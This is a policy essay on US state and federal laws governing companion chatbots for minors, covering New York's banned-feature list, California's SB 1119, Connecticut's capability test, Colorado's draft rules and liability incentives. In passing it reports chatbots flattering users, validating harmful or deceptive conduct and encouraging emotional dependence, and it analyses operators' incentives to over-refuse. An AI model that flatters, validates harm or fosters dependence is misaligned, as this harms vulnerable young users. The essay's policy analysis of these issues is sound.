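Suppose a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks on Tuesday about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot isn't allowed to use what it knows about the allergy to warn the child, because this is physical health information disclosed in an earlier session. The text doesn't define a session, so an operator might argue that a conversation left open overnight is a single one, but the twelve-hour limit would apply anyway.

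In this case the rule is clear but produces the wrong result. The drafters could have added an exception for safety, as the European Commission did in its proposed KIDS Act, or let parents switch memory back on, as SB 1119 does. Operators may be able to partly work around the problem, since the law restricts only information "acquired from the user" and a parent could perhaps enter the allergy separately. A chatbot could also ask about allergies whenever food comes up.

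The same clause could have worse effects in a mental health crisis. If a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks for help with an essay about a character's suicide, Monday's message is the best reason to treat Tuesday's request with care. The clause restricts any design feature that uses such information during an interaction, which, read literally, could include a safety system that checks for warning signs across sessions. Peart and colleagues found that most models already miss signs scattered through a single long conversation. The clause may discourage operators from connecting signs across days, which seems likely to make this problem worse.

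The law defines an unsafe feature as one that generates prohibited output "at any point" during an interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a single unexpected reply could make an operator liable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot sends minors in New York two million replies a day and that one in a million, or two a day, breaks the rules. If a court counted each reply separately and imposed the maximum penalty, the operator would owe $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. A filter could stop those two replies, but if it wrongly blocked one safe reply in a thousand, it would also block about 2,000 safe replies a day.

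The law prohibits "design features" that generate these outputs, so operators could argue that a one-in-a-million accident is a malfunction, not a feature. The attorney general could reply that the model is part of the design, and that "at any point" would mean little if operators could dismiss isolated outputs as accidents. An attorney general with limited staff is unlikely to sue over one compliment, but a company's lawyers also have to advise on what the law allows the next attorney general to do.

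### Industry objections and the replies

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group argues that companies might have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, and that the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version, adds that poorer students would be hurt most because they use AI tools in place of private tutors.

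Supporters have partly answered the point about education. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference endorsed the original bill in the New York State Senate's announcement. Thomas said chatbots could be powerful learning supports when no teacher or parent is available, and saw clear boundaries as a way to keep those benefits. A chatbot can explain fractions without claiming feelings or friendship, and the exemption covers a coding assistant that can discuss only code. Tech:NYC's warning seems overstated on these points.

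It is more convincing about memory and role play. A tutoring app that remembers a pupil's dyslexia is using health information from an earlier session. A history app that answers questions in the character of Abraham Lincoln suggests that it is a real person. The text makes no exception for either, although both are ordinary uses of educational software.

The Tech Oversight Project's reply was less helpful. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed because it was written by lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". That may be a good reason to trust the drafters' motives, but a tutoring company still wouldn't know whether its app can remember that a student has dyslexia. The attorney general could clarify this through rules, but the law doesn't require them. An operator that can't tell what any rules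 will contain has good reason to be cautious.

### "Foreseeably capable" in California and Connecticut

A law can prohibit giving children any chatbot that might produce certain outputs, rather than prohibiting the outputs themselves. California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill that Common Sense Media sponsored and Newsom vetoed, took this approach. Its test was whether a chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of listed behaviour, which included encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

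This standard appeals to parents because they don't have to wait for a chatbot to harm someone, and an operator can't excuse a dangerous product by showing that it tried hard. But the word "capable" is too broad. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next fragment of text from a range of possibilities, each with its own probability. Safety training can make a harmful continuation extremely unlikely, but it almost never makes one impossible, and a determined user can raise the odds. Nearly every model is therefore literally capable of nearly every output. "Foreseeably" hardly narrows this, because operators know that their safeguards sometimes fail. Read literally, the standard would leave teenagers with almost no chatbots.

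This is why Newsom warned about a total ban. A court might have read "capable" to mean a real tendency rather than a bare possibility, but operators would have had to decide whether to keep serving minors before they knew how a court would read it. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119, Newsom promised to develop a new bill under which young people could use AI safely. Common Sense Media then worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child safety groups objected, but SB 1119 grew partly out of its framework. Common Sense Media has therefore backed a ban on capabilities in California, a compromise with a leading operator there, and a list of banned features in New York.

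Nobody could check Newsom's prediction because AB 1064 never took effect, but a 2026 Connecticut law may make that possible. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the law forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. This is very close to the wording Newsom rejected. The list of harmful interactions is broader than in other states' companion laws and includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions. The law also covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which seems to include ChatGPT. It takes effect in 2027, so operators have not yet had to choose how to respond.

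If Newsom was right, we can expect operators to start excluding minors in Connecticut. Neighbouring Rhode Island is a useful comparison because its companion law also takes effect in 2027 but places no heightened duties on operators when the user is a minor, according to Tobey and colleagues. If a chatbot excludes teenagers in Hartford but not in Providence, the Connecticut formula is the likely reason. Character.AI's ban on minors wouldn't be evidence of this, because it came earlier and for other reasons.

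It would be more informative if few operators withdrew than if many did. Connecticut has roughly a tenth of California's population, so an operator loses relatively little by no longer serving teenagers there. Some operators that withdraw might still have stayed in California under AB 1064. But if few withdraw even from Connecticut, Newsom's fear was probably exaggerated. The main alternative explanation would be that operators expect Connecticut not to enforce its law, and the first lawsuit there would help to show whether they are right.

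### Banning companions for minors outright

Some legislators would avoid the drafting problem by keeping minors off companion chatbots altogether. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, has a separate column for bans on minors' access. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would require operators to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions, with criminal penalties for conduct such as knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that encourage minors to harm themselves. Congress had not enacted it by the end of November 2026.

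A ban on companions for minors is clear to operators once they know what counts as a companion. But if the definition covers only products like Replika, teenagers can move to ChatGPT and have much the same conversations there. If it covers ChatGPT too, teenagers also lose homework help. New York's list is meant to avoid this choice by banning the features that make a chatbot a companion while letting children use the rest.

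For minors, New York's 2026 law comes close to banning dedicated companion apps. The state's 2025 law defines a companion partly by its unprompted emotional questions and its use of remembered personal details. The 2026 law prohibits such questions with minors and much of that use of personal details. Common Sense Media would not object, since its founder, James Steyer, argued when Gonzalez introduced the bill that nobody under 18 should use unsafe companion chatbots. A 16-year-old in New York who already relies on a companion app could lose most of it on 1 January, and the law does not require the operator to phase in the change or give notice.

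The list has an advantage over a ban when age checks fail or haven't happened. Under S9051B, a teenager who refuses to prove her age still gets the restricted version of the chatbot. Under a ban, the operator would have to turn her away, and if she got in with her older brother's ID, she would be talking to a product built on the assumption that all its users are adults.

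## The case for documented reasonable measures

New York's list holds operators responsible for what their chatbots do. Under the third position, they are instead responsible for looking for risks, taking reasonable steps to address any they find, and keeping a record.

Under a duty to take reasonable measures, isolated failures such as the two rule-breaking replies a day in the previous section's example would not be a breach by themselves. A prosecutor would have to identify a precaution that the operator should have taken, and might point to the filter that stops both replies but wrongly blocks 2,000 safe ones. The operator could reasonably reject that filter if the bad replies are overblown compliments, but probably not if they encourage self-harm.

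Under this approach, the operator applies the Hand formula before anyone is hurt, weighing the burden of a precaution against the expected harm and recording the result. A careful operator can then use that record in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. The approach also leaves room for useful products. For example, a tutoring app can keep remembering that a pupil has dyslexia if the operator has checked that the memory does no harm.

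### SB 243 and private suits

California's SB 243 was a modest start. An operator may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains and publishes a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must make that disclosure regardless, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

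According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum helps users because a missed notice rarely causes a loss that can be measured in dollars, but the total can grow quickly. If a software update switched off the break reminder for 50,000 teenagers, and a court accepted that each was injured and counted one violation each, the operator would owe $50 million. That outcome is unlikely because the teenagers would have to prove they were injured.

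SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's special duties to known minors with a much longer set. The deletion of the old duties has no delayed start date, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. California therefore seems to have neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits for those six months. The crisis protocol and the right to sue for $1,000 remain in force throughout.

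### What SB 1119 requires

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires an operator to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the test results for each type of harm the law covers and describe the methods, including any public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run). An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why. After the assessment, the operator must "take and document measures that reasonably mitigate" each risk it identified.

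An operator that admits children must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. Much of this resembles New York's list, but here a lapse is not automatically a violation.

Some of the other requirements leave less to judgment:

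- **Time.** The two-hour daily limit counts all of the operator's companion chatbots together, and only a parent with a linked account can change it or the one-hour limit on sessions.
- **Memory.** For users aged 16 and 17, the text seems to let operators leave memory on by default if they have effective guardrails. For younger users it stays off unless a parent allows it. The restriction doesn't apply to information needed for the child's safety, so a chatbot could warn a child about peanuts on the strength of an allergy mentioned the day before.
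- **Alerts.** If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so could seriously endanger the child.

Large operators need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, or sooner if an update increases the risk to children. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

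Legislators settled several of these terms in the final amendments, as the successive versions of the bill published by CalMatters (2026) show. The amendments removed a general duty of care, which had accompanied the documented measures and required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". They also removed punitive damages and a clause that made every prohibited output a separate violation. Finally, they limited family lawsuits to the duties that directly concern children's use, such as the crisis protocol and default settings. A family therefore can't sue merely because an operator skipped its risk assessment, although a prosecutor can.

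The parental alert requirement also changed. The earlier wording would have required an operator to notify parents within 12 hours whenever it knew, or should have known, of conversations "related to suicide or self-harm". Read literally, that would have required an alert when a student wrote about *Hamlet*.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing a Politico report, says that Altman sought to speak to the governor in the week of these amendments. It was unclear whether he influenced them, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. OpenAI endorsed the bill in a letter, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), dated the same day as the final amendments. The letter supports the risk assessments, audits and parental tools, and argues that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns.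 It does not mention that memory also gives users a reason to come back.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days earlier, with parental controls and alerts already in place, so the law is probably less of a burden for it than for a rival starting from nothing. But the letter presents continued access for 13- to 17-year-olds as one of the bill's main merits, so at least one large operator doesn't expect this duty to force teenagers off its product.

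Other companies had objections. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter on the March version, called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. By July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition was objecting to overly prescriptive and burdensome obligations, which is nearly the opposite of objecting that a duty is vague. American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

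The final text partly addresses both groups' concerns. One risk assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, an assessment made for another law can count, and smaller companies get a reprieve from audits. But a startup must still test for each covered harm and build parental controls. Revenue is also a poor guide to risk, since a small company that sells only intense companionship may pose more risk per user than a large one whose chatbot mostly helps with algebra.

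### Severe harm to a reasonable child

How much an operator must assess and mitigate depends on which harms the law covers. Physical harm, including suicide and self-injury, need only be reasonably foreseeable. For psychological effects, the law covers only "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". This phrase is unchanged from the July version.

The statute doesn't define "severe". An operator could borrow a clinical threshold, such as the score on a depression questionnaire at which a doctor would normally offer treatment. It would then need to know how many children cross that threshold because of the chatbot, excluding those who would have become depressed anyway. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of 15-year-olds became severely depressed in a given year without a companion and 5.5% did with one, a study would need roughly 30,000 teenagers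 in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few operators have that many, and none has them before release, when the assessment is due.

In practice operators will have to measure the chatbot's behaviour instead. They can run simulated conversations, count how often the chatbot discourages a child from seeing friends, and rely on outside research to connect that behaviour to harm. The statute seems to expect this, since it refers to evaluations and benchmarks rather than clinical trials.

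"A reasonable child" is harder to define. The phrase adapts the reasonable person of negligence law, and it means operators don't have to plan for every unusual sensitivity. But the children most at risk from a companion are often isolated or already depressed. An operator could leave out a harm that affects only depressed teenagers if the reasonable child is a typical one, but would have to include it if the phrase means a child responding reasonably in that user's circumstances.

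The July version would have supported the second reading, because it required assessments to consider known vulnerabilities, differences between age groups and data from actual use. The enacted text has no such requirement. A court might still adopt the broader reading, so a prudent operator would simulate users of different ages and some with a history of depression.

If Tom were 15, the operator could argue that most teenagers don't stop attending lessons because of a chatbot. His family could reply that it is ordinary for a teenager to be lonely at a new school and to want to talk to something that will answer at midnight.

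### From sycophancy to flattery

The other disputed phrase, "excessively sycophantic", was later removed from the bill. The July version required measures against such responses. It defined a response as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and as excessively so if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The second part of this definition closely follows California's definition of a dark pattern, a manipulative interface design.

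An operator would have had to measure both. To measure engagement, it could have given a random group of users a more agreeable version of the chatbot and compared how long they stayed with how long other users did. But engagement had to be the *primary* purpose or effect, and an operator could have said that it was training for user satisfaction. The committee's explanation of sycophancy would have supported that argument, because it attributes sycophancy to training on human feedback, which can lead a model to favour answers that confirm what users already believe.

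Measuring autonomy is harder, though not impossible. The committee cites an experiment by Stanford computer scientists in which a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. An operator could run a similar experiment, at least with adults.

In August legislators changed the wording to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". An operator can test for this by having people read a sample of replies next to the pupil's work and mark any praise the work doesn't deserve, without having to prove anything about motives or autonomy. The new wording also allows warranted praise, such as "Telling someone about this took courage" when a child has just confided something painful. It is unclear whether New York's flat ban on flattery allows the same sentence.

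The new wording covers only part of the problem. If a girl writes that her friends secretly hate her, and the chatbot agrees that she is right not to trust them, it has neither praised nor flattered her. The July definition, which was about validation, might have covered that reply. The Stanford study also concerned validation. It found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. Legislators made the rule easier to apply by leaving out validation, which may be the more harmful form of sycophancy.

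### Making "reasonable" more definite

Most states that regulate companion chatbots require some version of reasonable measures. The table combines the September survey of 12 states by Tobey and colleagues with the later laws of California and New York. All 12 surveyed states also require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol.

| State | Main approach to minors | In effect |
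|---|---|---|
| California | Risk assessment, reasonable measures and fixed defaults | SB 243 now; most of SB 1119 from July 2027 |
| New York | List of banned features | 2025 law now; list from January 2027 |
| Hawaii | Reasonable measures | Now |
| Colorado, Georgia | Reasonable measures, plus a duty to estimate age (narrower in Georgia) | 2027 |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington | Reasonable measures | 2027 |
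| Connecticut | No chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | No heightened duties | 2027 |

Operators in these states still need to know what "reasonable" means. The final amendments to California's SB 1119 removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations under the bill, so operators there may have to wait for court rulings.

Colorado's 2026 Chatbot Safety Act did not require detailed rules, but the Attorney General's office thought they would make operators' obligations clearer, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), lists what officials would consider when judging measures against emotional dependence. They would look at whether the operator periodically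 tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, whether the safeguards still worked after updates, whether it monitored the chatbot and acted on user reports, and whether it promptly fixed weaknesses. The draft names behaviours to test for, such as using guilt or loneliness to keep a child talking.

The draft gives an engineering team concrete steps it can start on right away. It also defines what counts as an evidence-based method for measuring suicidal ideation, which SB 243 doesn't. Researchers must have validated the method, and the draft gives examples such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. But most of the examples are questions for a clinician to ask or a patient to answer, so an operator would still have to show that software reading ordinary conversation reaches similar results.

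The draft does less to prevent over-restriction. None of its factors for reasonable measures concerns what users lose when a chatbot is restricted. When officials judge whether a safeguard against sexual content is technically feasible, they may consider whether the operator could have chosen not to release the chatbot, an option that is always feasible.

The draft's main check on over-restriction is the annual report, in which operators would state what share of their crisis referrals went to users who had expressed suicidal ideation or a risk of self-harm. If 6,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 referrals were warranted, the figure would be 60%, and public authorities would know that the other 4,000 were false positives. An operator could raise this figure by responding only to the most explicit statements, so officials would also have to consider missed cases, which the draft requires operators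 to address.

When a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information, Oregon requires the operator to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what further intervention the chatbot provides. Under this standard, legislators don't have to update the law as treatment improves, and operators can draw on clinicians' experience in weighing the harm of intervening against the harm of holding back. But clinical practices depend on a professional who can see the patient, ask follow-up questions and arrange care. Until clinicians agree on what a chatbot should do in their place, each side in a lawsuit can hire an expert to support its own view of best practice.

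Australia's online safety code sorts services into tiers, with heavier obligations for those that pose more risk. A low-risk service can then avoid precautions designed for Replika, while a small company with a dangerous product must still take them, even though its size can exempt it from audits in California. But someone has to decide which tier a service belongs in before its operator's obligations are clear. Tiers also work better when risk is fairly constant across a service, and the same chatbot may be harmless to one teenager and dangerous to another.

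Of the three approaches, Colorado's seems the most useful for cases like Tom's because it directs operators to test for growing dependence. It would be even better if its factors included each safeguard's effect on users who were never in danger.

### Safe harbours

Even detailed factors leave an operator unsure whether it has done enough, but a safe harbour could remove that doubt. A legislature might provide, for example, that an operator is not liable for failing to prevent self-harm if it tested long conversations before release, published its error rates, and fixed serious weaknesses within 30 days. In a weaker version, a court would presume that such an operator had acted reasonably unless the claimant proved otherwise.

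Neither California statute contains a safe harbour, nor do Colorado's draft rules. SB 1119, like SB 243, leaves operators' other legal duties in place, so a company could pass every audit and still lose a negligence case. Oregon's clinical wording sets a standard but does not protect operators who meet it. Complying with a code such as Australia's may satisfy a regulator, but would not by itself defeat an injured user's claim.

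The nearest equivalent in SB 1119 is its exemption for operators that exclude children, but the bill offers no comparable protection to operators that serve children with great care.

Documentation can also be used against the operator. If a risk assessment records that late-night use may deepen dependence, and the operator accepts that risk to help users who can't sleep, a claimant's lawyer has written evidence that the harm was foreseeable. SB 1119 makes audit reports confidential once they reach the attorney general, but it doesn't bar a claimant from seeking the operator's copy. An operator worried about liability might write bland assessments, or block late-night use to avoid recording the trade-off. A safe harbour would make it less risky for operators to record such trade-offs candidly.

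A common worry is that operators would do only what the safe harbour requires. Legislators could reduce that risk by making the protection depend on test results, including false-positive rates, and by setting the conditions to expire every few years. They could also deny the protection to any operator that knew its safeguards were failing.

Business groups have asked Colorado for something milder. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this statement doesn't bind future enforcement. The Chamber wants the rules to include the promise, give companies a chance to correct a violation after notice, and define "repeated" violations as systemic or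 uncorrected ones, not isolated errors. A chance to correct makes sense for a missing disclaimer, but much less for a failed crisis protocol, because a user may already have died by the time the company receives its first notice.

### Paperwork and fixed limits

Parents and child safety advocates worry that the rules restrict too little. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents of harmed children consider the state's law weak because "reasonable measures" leaves too much to technology companies. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay have also urged Colorado to strengthen its rules.

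SB 1119 shows how a process could become mere paperwork. The auditor reports on whether the operator "established and adhered to policies and practices", so an operator could get a favorable report by following a poor policy. The operator also chooses and pays the auditor. The public sees only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can request the full report only for cause. The final amendments removed a provision that would have given qualified researchers access to audit data.

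The auditor must describe the tests of whether the mitigations worked. Unless a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027, the lead auditor must sign the results under penalty of perjury, and the operator can't make the auditor's payment depend on them. These rules make dishonest audits risky but do little to prevent shallow ones. Publishing error rates in a common format, much as Colorado proposes for crisis referrals, would let outsiders compare operators without relying on anyone's summary.

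SB 1119 requires operators to study their own product, and they can object that it imposes a one-hour session limit whatever the study finds. Even if an operator showed that its safeguards work as well in the third hour as in the first, it would have to stop a 17-year-old revising for an exam after an hour. If no parent has linked an account, nobody can lift the limit. The rule on memory has a safety exception, but the time limit doesn't, so a teenager who begins to talk about self-harm after 59 minutes could lose the conversation a minute later. The operator would still have to offer a crisis referral.

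A fixed limit still has advantages. Parents can understand it, prosecutors can check it, and it works even if the operator's tests were bad. The statute refers to the risk that safety measures will degrade as conversations accumulate, which is hard to rule out before release. A one-hour limit is therefore a sensible starting point for an operator with no evidence that its safety measures work, but it is harder to defend for one with good evidence. SB 1119 could accommodate both if it let operators extend the limit once an independent auditor had confirmed their results, and let any conversation about self-harm continue until the child had reached help.

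## The case that vague duties make operators restrict too much

Critics of the new laws expect that if operators can't predict what a court will call reasonable, they will cut back on anything that might get them sued. The most detailed version of this argument is in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank.

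ITIF argues that people disagree about what counts as harm, so operators can't tell exactly what a duty to prevent it requires. Even weak lawsuits are expensive to defend. Services may therefore make it harder for minors, and perhaps for everyone, to get help with mental health, suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Teenagers often take these subjects to a chatbot because they don't feel safe raising them at home. An operator that has to keep "sexual" conversations away from minors must decide whether a question about sexual orientation counts. If it blocks the question to protect itself, a gay teenager may have nobody else to ask.

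### What the critics would accept

ITIF supports some duties, including crisis protocols like the one in SB 243 and better parental controls. It would require companions that act as teachers or therapists to report abuse, as people in those jobs must. It also praises a Utah law that requires testing to ensure that a mental health chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. That standard leaves about as much to judgment as a duty of care does, so ITIF can't be against all open-ended standards. Its earlier *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* criticised a "duty of loyalty" in a North Carolina bill as vague but called rules on disclosure and manipulative reward systems reasonable.

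The digital rights group EFF prefers targeted enforcement against bad actors and privacy laws that protect everyone. It mainly objects to the GUARD Act, the federal bill to keep minors off AI companions. Congress has narrowed the bill, but EFF thinks the definition of a companion could still cover a customer service bot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer. This vagueness is about which products the law covers, so a clearer duty of care wouldn't fix it. The maximum fine has risen from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, and EFF expects small developers in particular to block younger users or disable conversational features. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* goes further and calls the bill unconstitutional.

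Trade groups made the vagueness argument most directly against California's SB 1119. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the original ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague to comply with and invited censorship, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to prohibit "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. New York's law takes roughly that approach, but Tech:NYC calls it vague too, so some of these complaints might persist however a law is worded.

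In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge opposes broad age restrictions and worries that a federal liability bill would punish open-source developers for what other companies do with their models. It doubts that new liability laws are needed, since existing product liability law may already cover AI, but it wants companies that deploy chatbots to answer for harm to users of any age. Vague standards are not the paper's main subject, and it gives little support to people who object to them, because juries decide what was reasonable or defective under the existing law it would rely on.

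Several of these critics have financial ties to the industry. The trade groups represent companies that would have to comply. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Public Knowledge received at least $100,000 each from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024, although foundations provide most of its revenue and it caps each company's share at 10% of its budget. Its position would leave OpenAI liable, which suggests that its funding didn't determine that position. ITIF's views are closer to its donors' interests, but its prediction about how operators will behave depends on incentives that anyone can check.

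### Who pays for a reply and who pays for a refusal

An operator may have to pay if its chatbot's reply leads to an injury, but users bear nearly all of the loss when the chatbot withholds a useful reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply earns the operator $0.01 and is worth $1 to the user. If it turns out to be harmful, it does $1,000 of damage, and the operator pays all of it. A reply with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm has an expected damage of 10 cents, well below the $1 the user gains, so sending it is worthwhile overall. But the operator would be risking 10 cents to earn 1 cent, so it blocks the reply. It will block anything riskier than 1 in 100,000, although blocking is worthwhile overall only above about 1 in 1,000, so it over-restricts every reply whose risk falls between those two thresholds.

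Now suppose only one harmful reply in 100 leads to payment, because most injured people never sue or can't prove their case. A harmful reply costs the operator $10 on average, and its threshold moves to 1 in 1,000, which is where it should be. If only one in 10,000 leads to payment, the average cost is 10 cents, and the operator will send replies that have almost a 1 in 10 chance of doing $1,000 of damage.

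The mechanism critics describe is real, but whether it makes operators restrict too much or too little depends on enforcement. The operator restricts the right amount when the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the value it earns, which is 1% in this example. This result is uncomfortable because 99 out of 100 injured people would get nothing.

Enforcement also varies with the kind of harm. A family whose child has died may sue after finding months of conversations about suicide on the child's phone. Nobody is likely to sue over Tom, the student who withdrew into conversations with his companion and stopped going to lectures. An operator could therefore block too much talk of suicide while doing too little about dependence. Critics of vague duties and supporters of a general duty of care may each be right about different conversations.

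Fixed penalties can still cause over-restriction when enforcement is rare. If one harmful reply in 10,000 led to the GUARD Act's maximum fine of $250,000, the average fine per harmful reply would be $25, and the operator would block any reply with a risk of harm above 1 in 2,500. That is too strict for a reply that could do at most $1,000 of damage. This supports EFF's concern about the size of the fines, at least where they are disproportionate to the harm.

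Competition gives operators a reason to refuse less, because people who meet too many refusals may leave. If one refusal in 100 drives away a subscriber worth $9 in future profit, that adds 9 cents to the operator's cost per refusal, bringing it to 10 cents. With full liability, its threshold for refusing then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times too strict, down from 100 times.

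### Collateral censorship

Online platforms face a version of this problem that lawyers call collateral censorship, in which an intermediary suppresses other people's lawful speech to protect itself from liability. Felix Wu's *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) gives the example of a financial message board. If the board's operator is liable for defamation, it has a reason to delete every allegation of corporate wrongdoing, because it can't easily tell a whistleblower's true report from a malicious rumour.

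Fear of liability makes authors censor themselves, but Felix Wu argues that it makes intermediaries censor more. A whistleblower posting on a message board may want to warn people, build a reputation or get revenge, and probably already has the evidence. The board's operator gets none of these benefits, has thousands of other posts to check, and would lose almost no advertising revenue by deleting one post. Customers might punish an operator that deletes too much, but they often have few alternatives and can't see what was deleted.

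In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act addresses this problem by giving platforms broad immunity for what their users post. It is harder to say whether chatbot operators deserve similar protection, because no third party wrote the chatbot's reply. Felix Wu thinks immunity is wrong when the supposed intermediary is the speaker. But the test is whether a company has a speaker's interests, and an operator has no more stake in any one of its chatbot's replies than a message board's owner has in any one post.

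Chatbot operators have the same incentive to block too much as message board operators, but the case for immunity mostly doesn't apply to them. Someone defamed on a message board can still sue the author, whereas a user injured by a chatbot might have nobody to sue if its operator were immune.

Felix Wu also sees no need for immunity when the law imposes a duty designed for the intermediary itself. An internet provider that promises to scan e-mail for viruses should have to keep that promise, even though someone else wrote the virus. A duty written for companion operators could similarly take their incentives into account, for example by treating a high rate of wrongly blocked conversations as evidence of poor care. Operators would then have a reason to consider losses that otherwise fall only on users.

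### Uncertain standards can push either way

The examples so far assume that the operator knows what the law requires. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied companies that don't. Their 1985 working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, sets out the mathematics. A company unsure of the standard may take too little care because it might escape liability anyway, or too much because each additional precaution lowers its chance of being liable at all.

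Suppose an operator can choose between three levels of safeguards and bears their whole cost. The figures in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The last two columns show the cost of the safeguards plus the damages the operator can expect to pay.

| Safeguards | Cost | Expected harm | Chance a court finds negligence | Operator's total if every victim sues | Operator's total if one in five sues |
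|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0 | 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Sensible | 2 | 4 | 50% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Strict | 3.5 | 3 | 10% | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The sensible safeguards are best overall because their cost and the remaining harm total $6 million, compared with $10 million for loose safeguards and $6.5 million for strict ones. If the operator knew that courts would accept the sensible safeguards, it would choose them and pay only the $2 million they cost. When it doesn't know and every victim sues, strict safeguards are cheapest for the operator because they cut its chance of losing from 50% to 10%. When only one victim in five sues, loose safeguards are cheapest for it.

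The court in this example is as likely to accept the sensible safeguards as to reject them, and the operator still over-complies. Mistakes in both directions don't cancel out. As a general condition, Calfee and Craswell show that a company will take more care than is ideal when

F′(x) × L(x) > [1 − F(x)] × L′(x).

Here x is the ideal amount of risk for the company to take, L is the expected harm at that level, and F is the chance that a court finds the company liable. The primes mark how fast L and F rise as the company takes more risk. The left side is what the company gains from lowering its chance of being liable, and the right side is the benefit of extra care that it ignores because it might not have to pay.

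Whether operators restrict too much depends heavily on how courts calculate damages. In the table, an operator that falls slightly short of the court's standard pays for all the harm, including the $3 million that strict safeguards wouldn't have prevented. If it paid only for the harm that meeting the standard would have prevented, the sensible option would cost it about $2.5 million and become the cheapest. Calfee and Craswell find that over-compliance disappears under a rule like this, although under-compliance remains possible. They also show that courts could correct over-compliance by reducing damages or lowering the standard.

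Some of the conditions for over-compliance fit companion operators well. If a teenager dies and a court finds that the operator's negligence caused the death, it will normally award damages for the whole loss, not only for the share of the risk that better safeguards would have removed. Restriction also harms operators less than the model assumes, because much of the harm falls on users.

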